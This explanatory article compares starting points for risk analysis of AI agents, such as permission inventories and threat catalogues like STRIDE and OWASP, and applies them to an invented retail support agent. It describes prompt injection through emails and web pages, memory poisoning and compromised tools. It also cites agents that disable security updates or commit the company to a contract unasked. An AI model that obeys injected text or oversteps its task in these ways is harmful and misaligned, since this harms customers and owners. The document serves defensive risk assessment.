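# Whether the risk analysis of an AI agent should start from what the agent can reach

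## Agents, permissions and the places a risk analysis can start

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, connected to software tools and the credentials needed to use them. It chooses actions and carries them out. A chatbot's mistake leaves its user with a wrong answer, but an agent making the same mistake may already have sent the email, changed the record or paid the refund. An organisation that wants to use an agent therefore has to work out beforehand what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Specialists disagree about where this risk analysis should start. Some would list everything the agent can reach. Others would begin with a catalogue of known threats, with the people who might attack the agent, or with a model of the whole system and the losses its owners want to avoid.

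### How an agent acts

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. Tools are functions the agent can call, for example to send an email, query a database or run code. Engineers often call the scaffolding a harness. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, the model proposes next steps, while the harness determines what input the model receives, what it can do and what happens after an error.

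When a customer asks for a $35 refund, the harness sends the model its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the customer's message. The model replies with text in a set format that names the refund tool and fills in the order number and amount. Nothing has happened outside the agent yet. The harness parses the text and applies its own rules. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) sorts actions into those the harness allows automatically, those that need approval and those it prohibits. If the rules allow the refund, the harness calls the payment service with a credential, typically a secret key or token. The payment service checks the credential and issues the refund. The harness returns the result to the model, which picks the next step, and the loop repeats until the task is done. According to *SkVM* (2026), a paper on running the same agent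 skills in different harnesses, the agent never interacts with the outside world directly, because the harness dispatches every call.

The model's output therefore has to pass two checks before any money moves, one against the harness's rules and one against the payment service's rule about what that credential may do. A permission is an action that an access rule directly allows the agent to take on a given resource, for example "this token may issue refunds of up to $200". The payment service issues the refund if the token is valid and the amount is within the limit, regardless of why the model's output requested it.

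The runtime, which keeps the loop going and handles checkpoints, retries and timeouts, can cause effects of its own. If it repeats a refund request after a timeout, the customer may get the money twice even though the model issued only one request, unless the payment service detects the duplicate.

*Trustworthy agents* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, attributes an agent's behaviour to four layers working together: model, harness, tools and environment. The same agent has different access to data, and different stakes, on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone. A risk analysis therefore has to describe a specific deployment, and that description goes out of date. A harness contains its designers' assumptions about what the model cannot do, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that these go stale as the model improves. Likewise, an analyst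 who treats a model's inability to do something as a safeguard may lose that safeguard when the model improves.

An agent's reach is the data, systems, actions and destinations open to it. The reach its owners intended is called granted reach, as distinct from actual reach, which is everything possible for the agent. An inventory is a written record of the agent's identities, credentials, tools, data, systems and outgoing channels.

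### The vocabulary of risk

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) contains much of the standard vocabulary. An asset is anything whose loss, exposure or alteration would matter. For an agent, that means data, money, credentials and running services. NIST also counts intangibles such as reputation.

A threat is a way harm could happen. NIST's threat sources include human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as well as hostile attack. An agent's own conduct is another source. In its 2026 request, NIST separates attacks through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that cause harm anyway. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example of the last kind, in which an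 agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.

A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. CyBOK's *Risk Management Governance* (2021), part of a reference work on cyber security, gives the example of a software interface that could delete database tables if it received malicious input. That weakness is the vulnerability, and the hacker who supplies the input is the threat.

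Impact is the size of the harm. Likelihood, in NIST's account, has two parts: the chance that the event starts within a stated period, and the chance that harm follows once it has started. For attacks, analysts usually judge likelihood from the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. For accidents they use historical evidence and other data. Risk combines likelihood with impact. For a single event that can happen at most once in the period, the simplest version is

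risk = P(event starts) × P(harm, given that it starts) × size of the harm

though NIST prescribes no formula and leaves each organisation to choose one.

The current edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A note to the definition restates this in terms of threats that exploit the vulnerabilities of information assets. An analyst could start from objectives, following the definition, or from assets, following the note.

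In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. This works because the model receives both the owner's instructions and the fetched content as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attacker who puts malicious prompts in phishing emails to make an email-monitoring agent download malware. Web pages that an agent fetches during a search can also contain malicious instructions. The attacker needs no password in either case, because the agent acts with its own credentials.

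Least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task needs, long predates AI. The agencies give two mundane examples of breaking it: a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A large part of the rule's appeal is that following it requires knowing the task and the access controls, but not predicting which attack will come.

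### Four places to begin

The choice of where to start a risk analysis is older than AI agents. NIST SP 800-30 describes three options, which it calls "orientations". A threat-oriented analysis starts with threat sources and threat events and builds scenarios from them. Analysts look for vulnerabilities in the context of each threat and, if there is an adversary, infer the impact from what the adversary wants. An asset/impact-oriented analysis starts with critical assets and the consequences that most concern the organisation, then works back to the events that could produce those consequences. A vulnerability-oriented analysis starts with exploitable weaknesses, or with conditions that make harm more likely, and identifies what could take advantage of them and with what result.

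*Security Risk Assessment in Internet of Things Systems* (2018) says that the asset-oriented approach keeps attention on critical assets "rather than ephemeral threats", while the threat-oriented approach is better suited to current attacks.

The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 presented risk identification as a set of activities, with the identification of assets listed first. PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, a certification body's summary of the revision, reports that the new edition describes two approaches instead of spelling out those activities. In the event-based approach, analysts begin at a high level with the sources of risk, the aims of those sources and the parties they would affect, and then write strategic scenarios. This approach suits a broad survey and helps analysts judge how severe a scenario would be. In the asset-based approach, they examine assets, threats and vulnerabilities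 in detail and write operational scenarios, which they can use to estimate likelihood and choose specific remedies. The asset-based approach is close to NIST's asset/impact orientation. The event-based approach is harder to classify, though it comes close to starting with the attacker when the source of risk is a person with a goal.

A fourth tradition starts with the system as a whole. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contrasts this "system-driven" analysis with "component-driven" analysis, which examines hardware, software, data and staff one at a time. According to CyBOK, system-driven analysts first state what the system is for and what it must not do, then study how its parts depend on one another, and look at individual components last. The extra effort is worthwhile only where the interactions are complex, and component-driven analysis may work better for a simple office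 network. JD Supra's *UK NCSC revises risk management guidance* describes the NCSC's 2023 revision, which offers both approaches in a toolbox and encourages users to match the technique to the problem, but requires neither.

These traditions give four possible first steps for analysing an agent's risks. The attacker should be treated separately from the kind of event, because NIST's threat orientation covers both, and a checklist of events is very different from a profile of a fraudster. Weaknesses can turn up under any of the four headings. For instance, an unneeded permission is a weakness, and listing the agent's permissions reveals it.

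| Starting point | What the analysts write first | Whom they need first | What has to wait for a later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-centric | An inventory of valuable things and of the agent's permissions | Data owners and the administrators who issue credentials | How the harm would come about |
| Threat-centric | The known attacks and failures that apply to this agent | Security staff who follow published attacks | Harms that no catalogue yet contains |
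| Attacker-centric | A profile of who would misuse the agent, why and with what means | Fraud investigators and threat-intelligence analysts | Harm that happens without an attacker |
| System-centric | The losses to avoid and a model of how the parts work together | Managers, and the people who run each connected process | Faults in a single component, such as one badly configured token |

### What the order decides

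In principle the order should make no difference. NIST acknowledges that every orientation covers the same risk factors and involves the same activities in a different sequence. According to O'Reilly's *Scenario-Based Risk Assessment*, a handbook chapter, the British standard BS 7799-3 favours neither scenario-based nor asset-based assessment and treats the two as fundamentally identical.

That equivalence holds when analysts finish the analysis, but in practice they run out of time or money and discard material along the way. NIST lets an organisation decide that events below a certain impact need no further analysis. If analysts rank assets first and immediately apply such a cutoff, they may drop a low-value shared folder before asking whether the agent takes instructions from the documents in it. Analysts who start from a catalogue of attacks can instead miss a serious mistake that the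 agent could make without being attacked. NIST warns that the starting point can bias the results and leave some risks unidentified, and it suggests a second pass from another orientation. Few analysts would therefore defend using only one method, but they disagree about which should come first and shape the others.

CyBOK criticises NIST's procedure for identifying threats before vulnerabilities, because this order assumes that analysts can identify all the threats and map them to vulnerabilities. It suggests that organisations that use a lot of new technology look for vulnerabilities separately or first, so that they don't have to assume who or what the threat will be. Agents are new technology, so the criticism applies to them fairly strongly. But it isn't enough to favour starting from a list of permissions, since starting from a model of the system would also avoid the assumption.

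The first step also determines whose concerns are considered first. CyBOK observes that an operational employee may see the failure of one component as the biggest risk, while a senior manager focused on strategy may not consider that component important at all. If administrators draw up an inventory alone, it will probably list tokens accurately but be vague about which losses the business could survive. Managers who start with losses are likely to describe those well but miss details about the tokens.

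Official advice on agents has not settled where a risk analysis should start. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, which is a strong endorsement of starting with permissions. In the same guidance, they recommend threat modelling with published catalogues. They also recommend system-theoretic methods, because they consider component-level analysis insufficient when security risks often emerge from interactions between parts. An organisation could follow all of this advice and still not know which analysis to do first.

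### The example: a retailer's support agent

A single invented case makes the four methods easier to compare. A retailer uses an agent for customer support, and the agent has six capabilities:

- It reads a shared mailbox.
- It reads a database of 80,000 customers.
- It writes support tickets.
- It issues refunds of up to $200 each.
- It sends email to addresses outside the company.
- It fetches web pages.

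A cap holds refunds to 50 an hour. Overnight, nobody watches the agent for 12 hours.

The retailer has not named a likely attacker, recorded any past incidents or written down which losses it most wants to avoid. The analysts will need a method that either produces this information or works without it.

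## The case for starting with assets and permissions

To list what the support agent can reach, the retailer's analysts would need the tool descriptions in the harness and some help from the people who run the mailbox, the customer database and the payment service. They would not have to name an attacker, study past incidents or rank losses. Supporters of starting with this list value it mainly because it shows how much damage could result, even from a cause nobody foresaw.

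### The argument

In its simplest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An organisation can list an agent's permissions, but nobody can list all the threats to it.
2. An agent can do no more harm than its reach allows.
3. This limit holds whether the harm begins with an attack, a mistake or a bad goal.
4. The organisation should therefore list the agent's reach first.

Permissions can be counted because someone had to grant them. An administrator can look up the agent's token and its $200 limit in the payment service's records. There is no such record for threats, and an attacker can reword a malicious email in endless ways. Critics dispute whether organisations can list every permission in practice, since staff may connect agents or copy credentials without telling anyone.

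The claim that reach limits harm is close to a matter of definition. Let R be every effect within the agent's actual reach. Whatever goes wrong, the effects that follow are some part of R, so for any cause c

harm from c ≤ greatest harm possible within R

and this includes causes that the analysts have never heard of. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, treat an agent's standing permissions as an upper bound of this kind. The trouble is that a list of permissions may be smaller than R. An agent can also cause effects through other programs and through people, and no permission names those effects.

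Two scenarios from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies show what a list of an agent's permissions can reveal and what it can miss. In one, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then alter contracts and approve payments. A list of the agent's permissions would show why the tool mattered, even though it would rank low on a list of valuable assets. In the other scenario, an attacker compromises a scheduling component used by an agent that sorts support tickets, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A list of the ticket agent's own permissions would not include refunds.

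The same agencies say that privileges "directly determine" the level of risk an agent can introduce, which is best read as a claim about this upper limit. A retailer could give identical permissions to an agent that reads email from strangers and to one that reads only forms from its own staff. The worst outcome would be the same for both, but strangers could send malicious instructions only to the first agent.

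The third premise, that the cause makes no difference to the limit, makes the approach especially attractive for agents. The agencies describe an update agent with write access across a whole file system. An insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. If the agent had no permission to delete logs, they would remain whether the cause was a malicious request, a misread instruction or an unwise plan by the model.

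In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) argues that many risks of cloud-hosted agents come from excess privilege and don't require a new kind of vulnerability. An agent's tools often inherit credentials and network access from the machine they run on, whether or not the task requires them. Goel tested a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in four situations, running each ten times before adding any safeguards. In one situation, the agent used a command shell it did not need in four of the ten runs. In another, it followed instructions planted in a file in nine of the ten. Every run was unsafe in the other two situations, one with secrets stored in the agent's environment and one with a script that leaked secrets. None of these failures required a software flaw, but the rates don't indicate how often such agents cause damage in ordinary use, because Goel chose situations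 where the agent had excess privileges to misuse and counted any action outside the task as unsafe.

The third premise also depends on where the limits are enforced. Suppose the retailer's harness, rather than the payment service, caps refunds at 50 an hour. The cap would limit the refunds a model could issue by mistake, but an attacker who stole the token could bypass the cap by calling the payment service directly. The payment service has to apply the cap itself for the limit to be the same for mistakes and attacks.

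Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a list of what the agent can reach is useful, not that the analysis should start with it. Supporters can add that the other analyses depend on this list. For example, analysts who profile the support agent's likely attackers will think of refund fraud only if they know that the agent can pay refunds. Someone who prefers to start with losses can reply that analysts need to know what matters before they can tell which of several hundred permissions deserve attention. Adam Shostack, a well-known writer on threat modelling, also doubts that lists of assets help people much in finding threats.

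### Inventories before agents

Information security had asset-centric methods long before AI agents became a concern. In 1999 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published the framework for one such method, OCTAVE (Operationally Critical Threat, Asset, and Vulnerability Evaluation). As the Software Engineering Institute (2007) describes the original method, managers and staff from across a large organisation meet in workshops to identify their important information assets and choose the most critical. They record what security each critical asset needs and which threats could interfere with it. They then examine the computing infrastructure before identifying the risks and planning what to do about them.

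The institute learned from eight years of use that OCTAVE required so much data that some organisations got stuck before they could analyse and reduce their risks. It therefore produced a streamlined version, OCTAVE Allegro, which looks directly only at information. Everything else enters the analysis as a "container", meaning a person, object or technology that stores, transports or processes the information. For the retailer, the customer records would be the asset, and the containers would include the database, the ticket system, the support staff and the agent. Analysts who followed the records from one container to the next would notice that the agent can copy them into an outgoing email.

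Even Allegro involves some thought about losses before the asset inventory. In its first phase, the organisation writes down how it will measure risk, in line with its own objectives. It profiles its critical assets only after that.

Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) propose a narrower starting point in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, NIST's draft SP 800-154. Analysts first describe the system and the particular data they want to protect. They then select the ways an attacker could get at that data, describe the controls against each, and analyse the result. Aouad, writing for the threat-modelling company IriusRisk, notes that this focus leaves out outages in systems that don't hold the chosen data. If the retailer chose its customer records, it would examine the agent's database access closely but could miss the refund tool, which can lose money without exposing any records. In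 January 2025, almost nine years after releasing the draft, NIST said it planned to finalise it.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, puts inventory first in its CIS Controls, a prioritised list of security measures. Control 1 covers devices, and CIS justifies it by saying that "Enterprises cannot defend what they do not know they have." CIS's *Guide to Asset Classes* lists knowing one's environment among the few actions to take before any other safeguard. Under Control 1, an organisation records each device's owner and whether anyone has approved the device, and reviews the inventory at least twice a year. It also checks the inventory against the devices it can detect. If it has listed 180 of the 200 devices it detects, its accuracy score is 90%.

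NIST's Cybersecurity Framework puts asset inventories near the start. Version 1.1 opened with asset management. Version 2.0 (NIST, 2024) opens with a function called Govern, which covers risk strategy, roles and oversight, and asset management now comes first in the next function, Identify. It calls for inventories of hardware, software, suppliers' services and data, along with a representation of authorised data flows.

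This record is good evidence that organisations find inventories workable and useful. It is weaker evidence about agents, because a list of laptops records only what exists, while an agent's inventory must also record what the agent could do. Both bodies have started to adapt their advice. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies the NIST framework to AI. According to the National Law Review, it urges organisations to keep inventories of models, agents, software interfaces and their keys, datasets, and the permissions of AI features embedded in other products.

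CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) interprets the CIS Controls for agents. CIS's summary, *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, recommends access controls on every tool call and a strict list of allowed tools. It also treats an agent's memory as a sensitive asset, since anyone who can alter what the agent remembers can alter what it does. Sander (2026), in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, advises organisations to start with the first two CIS Controls by listing their models, agents, credentials and the servers that connect agents to tools. Sander writes for Astrix Security, the Companion Guide's principal author, which sells products in this area and so has a commercial interest in the advice.

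### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security executives, applies this approach to agents in detail. It defines three measures, illustrated here with the support agent's refunds.

| Measure | OpenAI's definition | The support agent's refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The agent's reach: data, systems, actions and destinations | The payment service and the customer accounts it can pay |
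| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible after security controls are enforced | Wrongful refunds of up to $200 each, at no more than 50 an hour |
| Maximum completed effect | The most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required | Everything it can refund before somebody looks in the morning |

Effective blast radius and maximum completed effect account for controls, which a list of permissions leaves out. OpenAI illustrates the difference with an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reach is broad because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages for people outside the company. If a person has to approve each message, the agent can't complete a disclosure through that route alone. But it has still read the records, and it may have another way to send the data out. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting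 both the data an agent can read and the external effects it can have.

A control counts towards these measures only if it still works when the model fails. OpenAI treats written instructions to an agent as guidance and relies for containment on independent controls, placed as close as possible to the effect they limit. For instance, a payment service should enforce payment thresholds, and a code repository should block unsafe changes. Putting "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions doesn't change the maximum completed effect.

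One of OpenAI's examples also shows why what an agent can reach has to be compared with its task. An invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount are both within the agent's limits, so someone checking only its permissions would see an ordinary payment. But renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

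The guide ends with seven actions for a chief information security officer. The opening action is to keep an inventory of all pilot and production agents, recording each one's accountable owner, business purpose, reachable systems and data, and possible actions. The officer then ranks the agents by blast radius, including how hard their effects are to reverse. Scenarios of failure and abuse come next, as something to document before giving any agent more reach. The remaining actions are to:

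- keep each agent's access within its task;
- test the safeguards under realistic conditions;
- review agents when their tools, data or autonomy change;
- prepare to intervene.

This order favours starting with reach, but OpenAI presents the three measures only as a quick way to assess a deployment, to be used "alongside traditional threat modeling". A separate chapter recommends STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat, and two catalogues of attackers' methods from the research organisation MITRE. Even there, OpenAI suggests that analysts can often start with the agent's keys and tokens and ask which services would be affected if somebody stole one. Analysts who already had an inventory could answer that question much more easily.

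### Singapore's capability framework

A long inventory can be hard to use, since an organisation with dozens of agents may have thousands of permissions, many of them near-duplicates under different product names. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) propose grouping them by capability, meaning a kind of action an agent can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework was developed largely at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. Under this framework, four competing web-search tools give an agent one capability, while a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub may give it several, because the agent can both read proposed changes and commit code.

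The framework attaches risks to each capability. Every entry in its risk register names the element of the system where the risk originates, how that element fails and the resulting hazard. There are three kinds of failure: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. In one entry, a malicious website manipulates an agent that has internet access, which could lead to almost any safety or security hazard. The support agent would have internet access and several other capabilities, including "business transactions" for its refunds and "official communication" for its emails. The risks under those headings include unauthorised transactions, leaked payment credentials and promises that the company can't keep.

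Each organisation then scores the risks from one to five for impact and likelihood and sets a threshold for each score. In a worked example, an invented company has a research agent that searches the web, and 38 risks apply to it. The company sets its thresholds at three for impact and four for likelihood, which leaves ten risks and 17 controls for them. A second invented company has a coding agent with more capabilities, which starts with 48 risks. This company is more cautious and sets both thresholds at three, so 25 risks remain.

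There is also a practical argument for starting with capabilities, separate from the argument about limits on harm. Ordinary developers can list capabilities, while Khoo and colleagues consider threat modelling too complex for many who have no security training. But the later steps of their framework partly undermine the main attraction of starting with reach, which was that it kept severe outcomes in view however unlikely they seemed. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support, so the register works like a catalogue of known threats. The likelihood threshold excludes further risks, and in the research agent's case it would remove one that scored five for impact and three for likelihood. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has not been evaluated empirically, and they include risks from combinations of capabilities among those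 that may remain after controls.

Other frameworks use a similar order. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) begins by profiling an agent's scope and capabilities, then maps them to a published repository of AI risks. Singapore issued a separate Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the first of its four parts is to "assess and bound the risks upfront", which is compatible with an inventory but doesn't require one.

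### Drawing up the support agent's inventory

The work starts with finding and listing the agents, including pilots and test copies. The retailer has one support agent in production, but its developers may also have a test copy that still holds live credentials. Each agent on the list needs an owner who can say what it is for, because nobody can judge whether a permission is excessive without knowing the agent's purpose.

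For each tool, the analysts next record which account the agent uses, who else uses that account and when the credential expires. They should get this directly from the mailbox, database and payment service, because the harness's configuration shows only what its developers intended. For example, if the agent logs in to the email service with the support manager's account, it can reach everything the manager can. The analysts also need to check the machine the agent runs on, because Goel's agent found secrets unrelated to its task on the machine it ran on.

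The next step is to list each tool's actions, because a tool's name doesn't show what the agent can do with it. Access to a "ticket system" could mean searching tickets, changing them or administering the whole service, and OpenAI advises organisations to assess such actions separately. It also warns that a read-only connection may gain a write action after an update. An inventory therefore needs a date and a rule for when to revise it.

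The analysts then record what data each action exposes and where its effects can go. They can easily miss some destinations. For example, fetching a web page also sends the page's address to an outside server, and an agent could put a customer's details in that address. If another company hosts the model, everything the agent reads may also go to that company.

Finally, the analysts ask whether each effect is reversible. Reading a record changes nothing in the database, but the retailer can't take the information back once it has left the company.

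| Action | Data or system within reach | Where the effect can go | Stated limit | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shared mailbox | Every message in the mailbox | The model's input | None | Not if the content is passed on |
| Read the customer database | 80,000 customer records | The model's input | None | Not if the records are passed on |
| Write support tickets | The ticket system | Support staff and any software that uses tickets | None | Usually, if earlier versions are kept |
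| Issue refunds | The payment service | Customers' payment accounts | $200 each, 50 an hour | Only by recovering the money |
| Send email | The email service | Any address outside the company | None | No |
| Fetch web pages | The public web | Any web server | None | Not for data sent in an address |

The only stated limits in the table apply to refunds, so that is the one row for which the analysts can calculate a maximum loss. Nobody watches the agent for 12 hours overnight, which gives

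50 refunds an hour × 12 hours × $200 = $120,000

or 600 refunds at the highest permitted amount. This assumes that the payment service enforces both limits and that the agent can find enough orders to refund. The exact wording of the cap matters too. If the count resets on the hour and the unwatched period runs from 8.30 in the evening to 8.30 in the morning, the period touches 13 clock hours, and the maximum rises to $130,000. The analysts can also see what different controls would achieve. Having someone check every four hours would bring the limit down to $40,000 between checks. A cap of ten refunds an hour would bring it down to $24,000 a night, but would delay legitimate refunds at busy times.

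The refund figure could distract the retailer from a larger exposure. The inventory lists database access and outgoing email in separate rows, but together they let the agent send customer records to anyone. OpenAI recommends explicitly testing such combinations. Because there is no stated limit on queries or messages, the maximum completed effect is the disclosure of all 80,000 records. The inventory doesn't put a price on that disclosure, but it would cost more than the $120,000 in refunds if the average cost per record were above $1.50.

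The table also doesn't show who can influence the agent. OpenAI's assessment questions include which low-trust inputs can affect an agent's plans or choice of tools. Anyone can write to the support agent's mailbox or publish a web page. Those are the obvious places for an outsider to insert instructions, even though their rows look harmless in a list of what the agent can do.

The retailer could act on the inventory before deciding which attack is most likely. It could have the database return only the record of the customer whose ticket is open, and have the email service send replies only to that customer's address. Zhu and Wang go further with a system that narrows an agent's permissions for each request. The agent doesn't need a refund tool to tell a customer where a parcel is, even though it needs one for other customers. In their end-to-end trials with language models, the full system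 completed no unsafe action, although it still accepted some unsafe requests as drafts that it did not carry out. They could eliminate those drafts only by making the agent substantially less useful.

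## The case for starting with a threat catalogue

The retailer knows from its inventory that it could lose up to $120,000 in refunds overnight, but it doesn't yet know what could cause that loss. A threat catalogue is a published list of known kinds of attack and failure. Analysts who start with one check whether each entry could happen to their agent.

### The argument

The retailer has recorded no incidents of its own, so a catalogue is its easiest way to learn from other people's. The best-known catalogue for agents comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Hundreds of people contributed to the catalogue. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that they designed the entries to respond to risks that agents had already shown, and they name an example for six of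 the ten. Some of these examples were demonstrations by researchers, with no known victims. One was EchoLeak, in which a hidden prompt made an office assistant leak data. Even so, a retailer's support and IT staff would be unlikely to think of all these examples on their own.

Supporters of inventories object that nobody can list every threat to an agent. A supporter of catalogues can reply that analysts only need to list every kind of threat, which is a much smaller task. A malicious email is still a prompt injection however the attacker words it, and a rule that a person must approve each refund works against every version. The main dispute is whether any existing list covers every kind.

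A catalogue also helps analysts estimate how likely an attack is, which is hard to do from a list of permissions. From the entry on prompt injection, an analyst can see that an agent that reads email from strangers is more exposed than one that reads only staff forms, even if their permissions are identical.

Finally, shared names let organisations compare results. If the retailer and its software supplier both test for memory poisoning, they can exchange findings without first explaining their systems to each other. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want industries to build shared threat taxonomies, partly to improve threat modelling. These comparisons are rough, since two companies can run very different tests under the same name.

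### STRIDE

The method is much older than AI agents. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999, and its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Threat | Meaning | How it could affect the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster writes from an address that resembles a customer's |
| Tampering | Altering data or code | Someone changes an order record so that it qualifies for a refund |
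| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | The agent uses the support manager's account, so the log can't show which of them issued a refund |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | The agent emails one customer's details to another |
| Denial of service | Making a service unavailable | Bogus claims use up the 50 refunds allowed each hour, and genuine customers wait |
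| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A customer, who can't issue refunds, gets the agent to issue one |

Analysts first draw a diagram of the system, showing the people and outside systems that interact with it, its processes, its data stores and the flows of data between them. They mark trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. They then check each element for the threats that apply to its type. In the usual version, all six threats apply to a process. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to an outside party, and only tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow or an ordinary data store.

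A simple diagram of the support agent might have two outside parties (customers and websites), two processes (the agent and the payment service), three data stores (the mailbox, the customer database and the ticket system) and eight data flows. That gives

(2 × 2) + (2 × 6) + (3 × 3) + (8 × 3) = 49 questions

Many of the answers will be short. But the repudiation question, for instance, brings up the problem of a name missing from a log, which a list of valuable things would probably leave out because a missing name isn't an asset.

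STRIDE fits agents imperfectly. Prompt injection works because the model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from text it has fetched. Analysts could file it under tampering, spoofing or elevation of privilege, but none of those labels describes that cause. Catalogues written for AI describe such causes directly.

### Catalogues written for AI and agents

The OWASP list is the shortest of the four main ones. It ranks ten broad risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, and suggests mitigations for each. OWASP (2025) calls it "a clear starting point" for reducing the risks of agents. The list dates from December 2025, and OWASP still offered that edition in August 2026.

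MITRE ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems in general and is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods used in ordinary computer intrusions. ATLAS is organised by tactic, meaning an attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access or getting data out. It lists techniques for each tactic, and its case studies show how attackers or researchers combined them. In 2025 MITRE added techniques specific to agents, including poisoning an agent's context and extracting data through its tools. An analyst can use ATLAS to trace an attack from start to finish, which is hard to do with a list of ten headings.

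MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, is closer to a method than a list. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. Analysts look for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross between layers.

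Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failure modes in April 2025. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, which can happen without an attacker. It also separates failures that are new with agents from those that already existed in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

These catalogues are not independent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to an earlier OWASP document, and leaders of Microsoft's red team sat on the review board for OWASP's list. A threat that appears in both is therefore less well confirmed than if Microsoft and OWASP had each found it separately. An organisation also has to choose which catalogue to use. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, a review of security frameworks that apply to AI, covers at least nine from NIST, MITRE and OWASP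 alone.

### Memory poisoning and compromised tools

Two entries show how much a catalogue can add to a list of permissions. The first is memory poisoning, ASI06 in OWASP's list. Many agents save notes for later use, such as a user's preferences, a summary of a document or an approach that worked. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this by putting misleading content in a document that the agent will read during routine work. The agent saves the content as a note and, much later, acts on it as part of what it already knows.

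This is hard to stop because the harm is delayed. A filter may have checked the document when it arrived and found nothing wrong, and when the agent later takes the harmful action, it appears to be reasoning normally from trusted context. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) reports a case from Cisco's research on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which a routine developer workflow could turn into a persistent prompt injection. An agent can also corrupt its memory without an attacker, by saving a mistaken inference and treating it as settled.

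The second entry is the compromise of a tool's supply chain, part of ASI04. Agents rely heavily on tools that other companies run. When an ordinary program uses a compromised component, the main danger is that the component runs harmful code. With an agent, the component's output also enters the model's context, so it can carry instructions. Anthropic considers the risk greatest for tools hosted remotely, because the operator can change how they behave after the customer has approved them, whereas a tool installed locally stays at a version the user can inspect. Anthropic says the main defence today is curation, which means choosing carefully which tools to allow.

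In the retailer's inventory, the row "fetch web pages" lists the public web as what the agent can reach. The inventory has no column for the company that runs the fetching tool. If a small supplier hosts that tool remotely, the supplier's security matters to the retailer even when every website the agent visits is harmless.

### The OWASP list applied to the support agent

The analysts can turn each of OWASP's entries into a question about the support agent.

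| OWASP entry | Question for the retailer | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Can an outsider's text change what the agent does? | Yes, anyone can write to the mailbox |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | Could an unclear request lead to wrong refunds? | Yes |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Whose account does the agent use? | Yes, if it shares a manager's account |
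| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | Who runs each tool, and can they change it? | Yes, if another company hosts a tool |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Can the agent run code? | Apparently not, though the harness needs checking |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Does the agent ever read what it wrote earlier? | Yes, if it reads old tickets |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Does it exchange messages with other agents? | No |
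| ASI08 Cascading failures | Does other software act on its tickets automatically? | Unknown |
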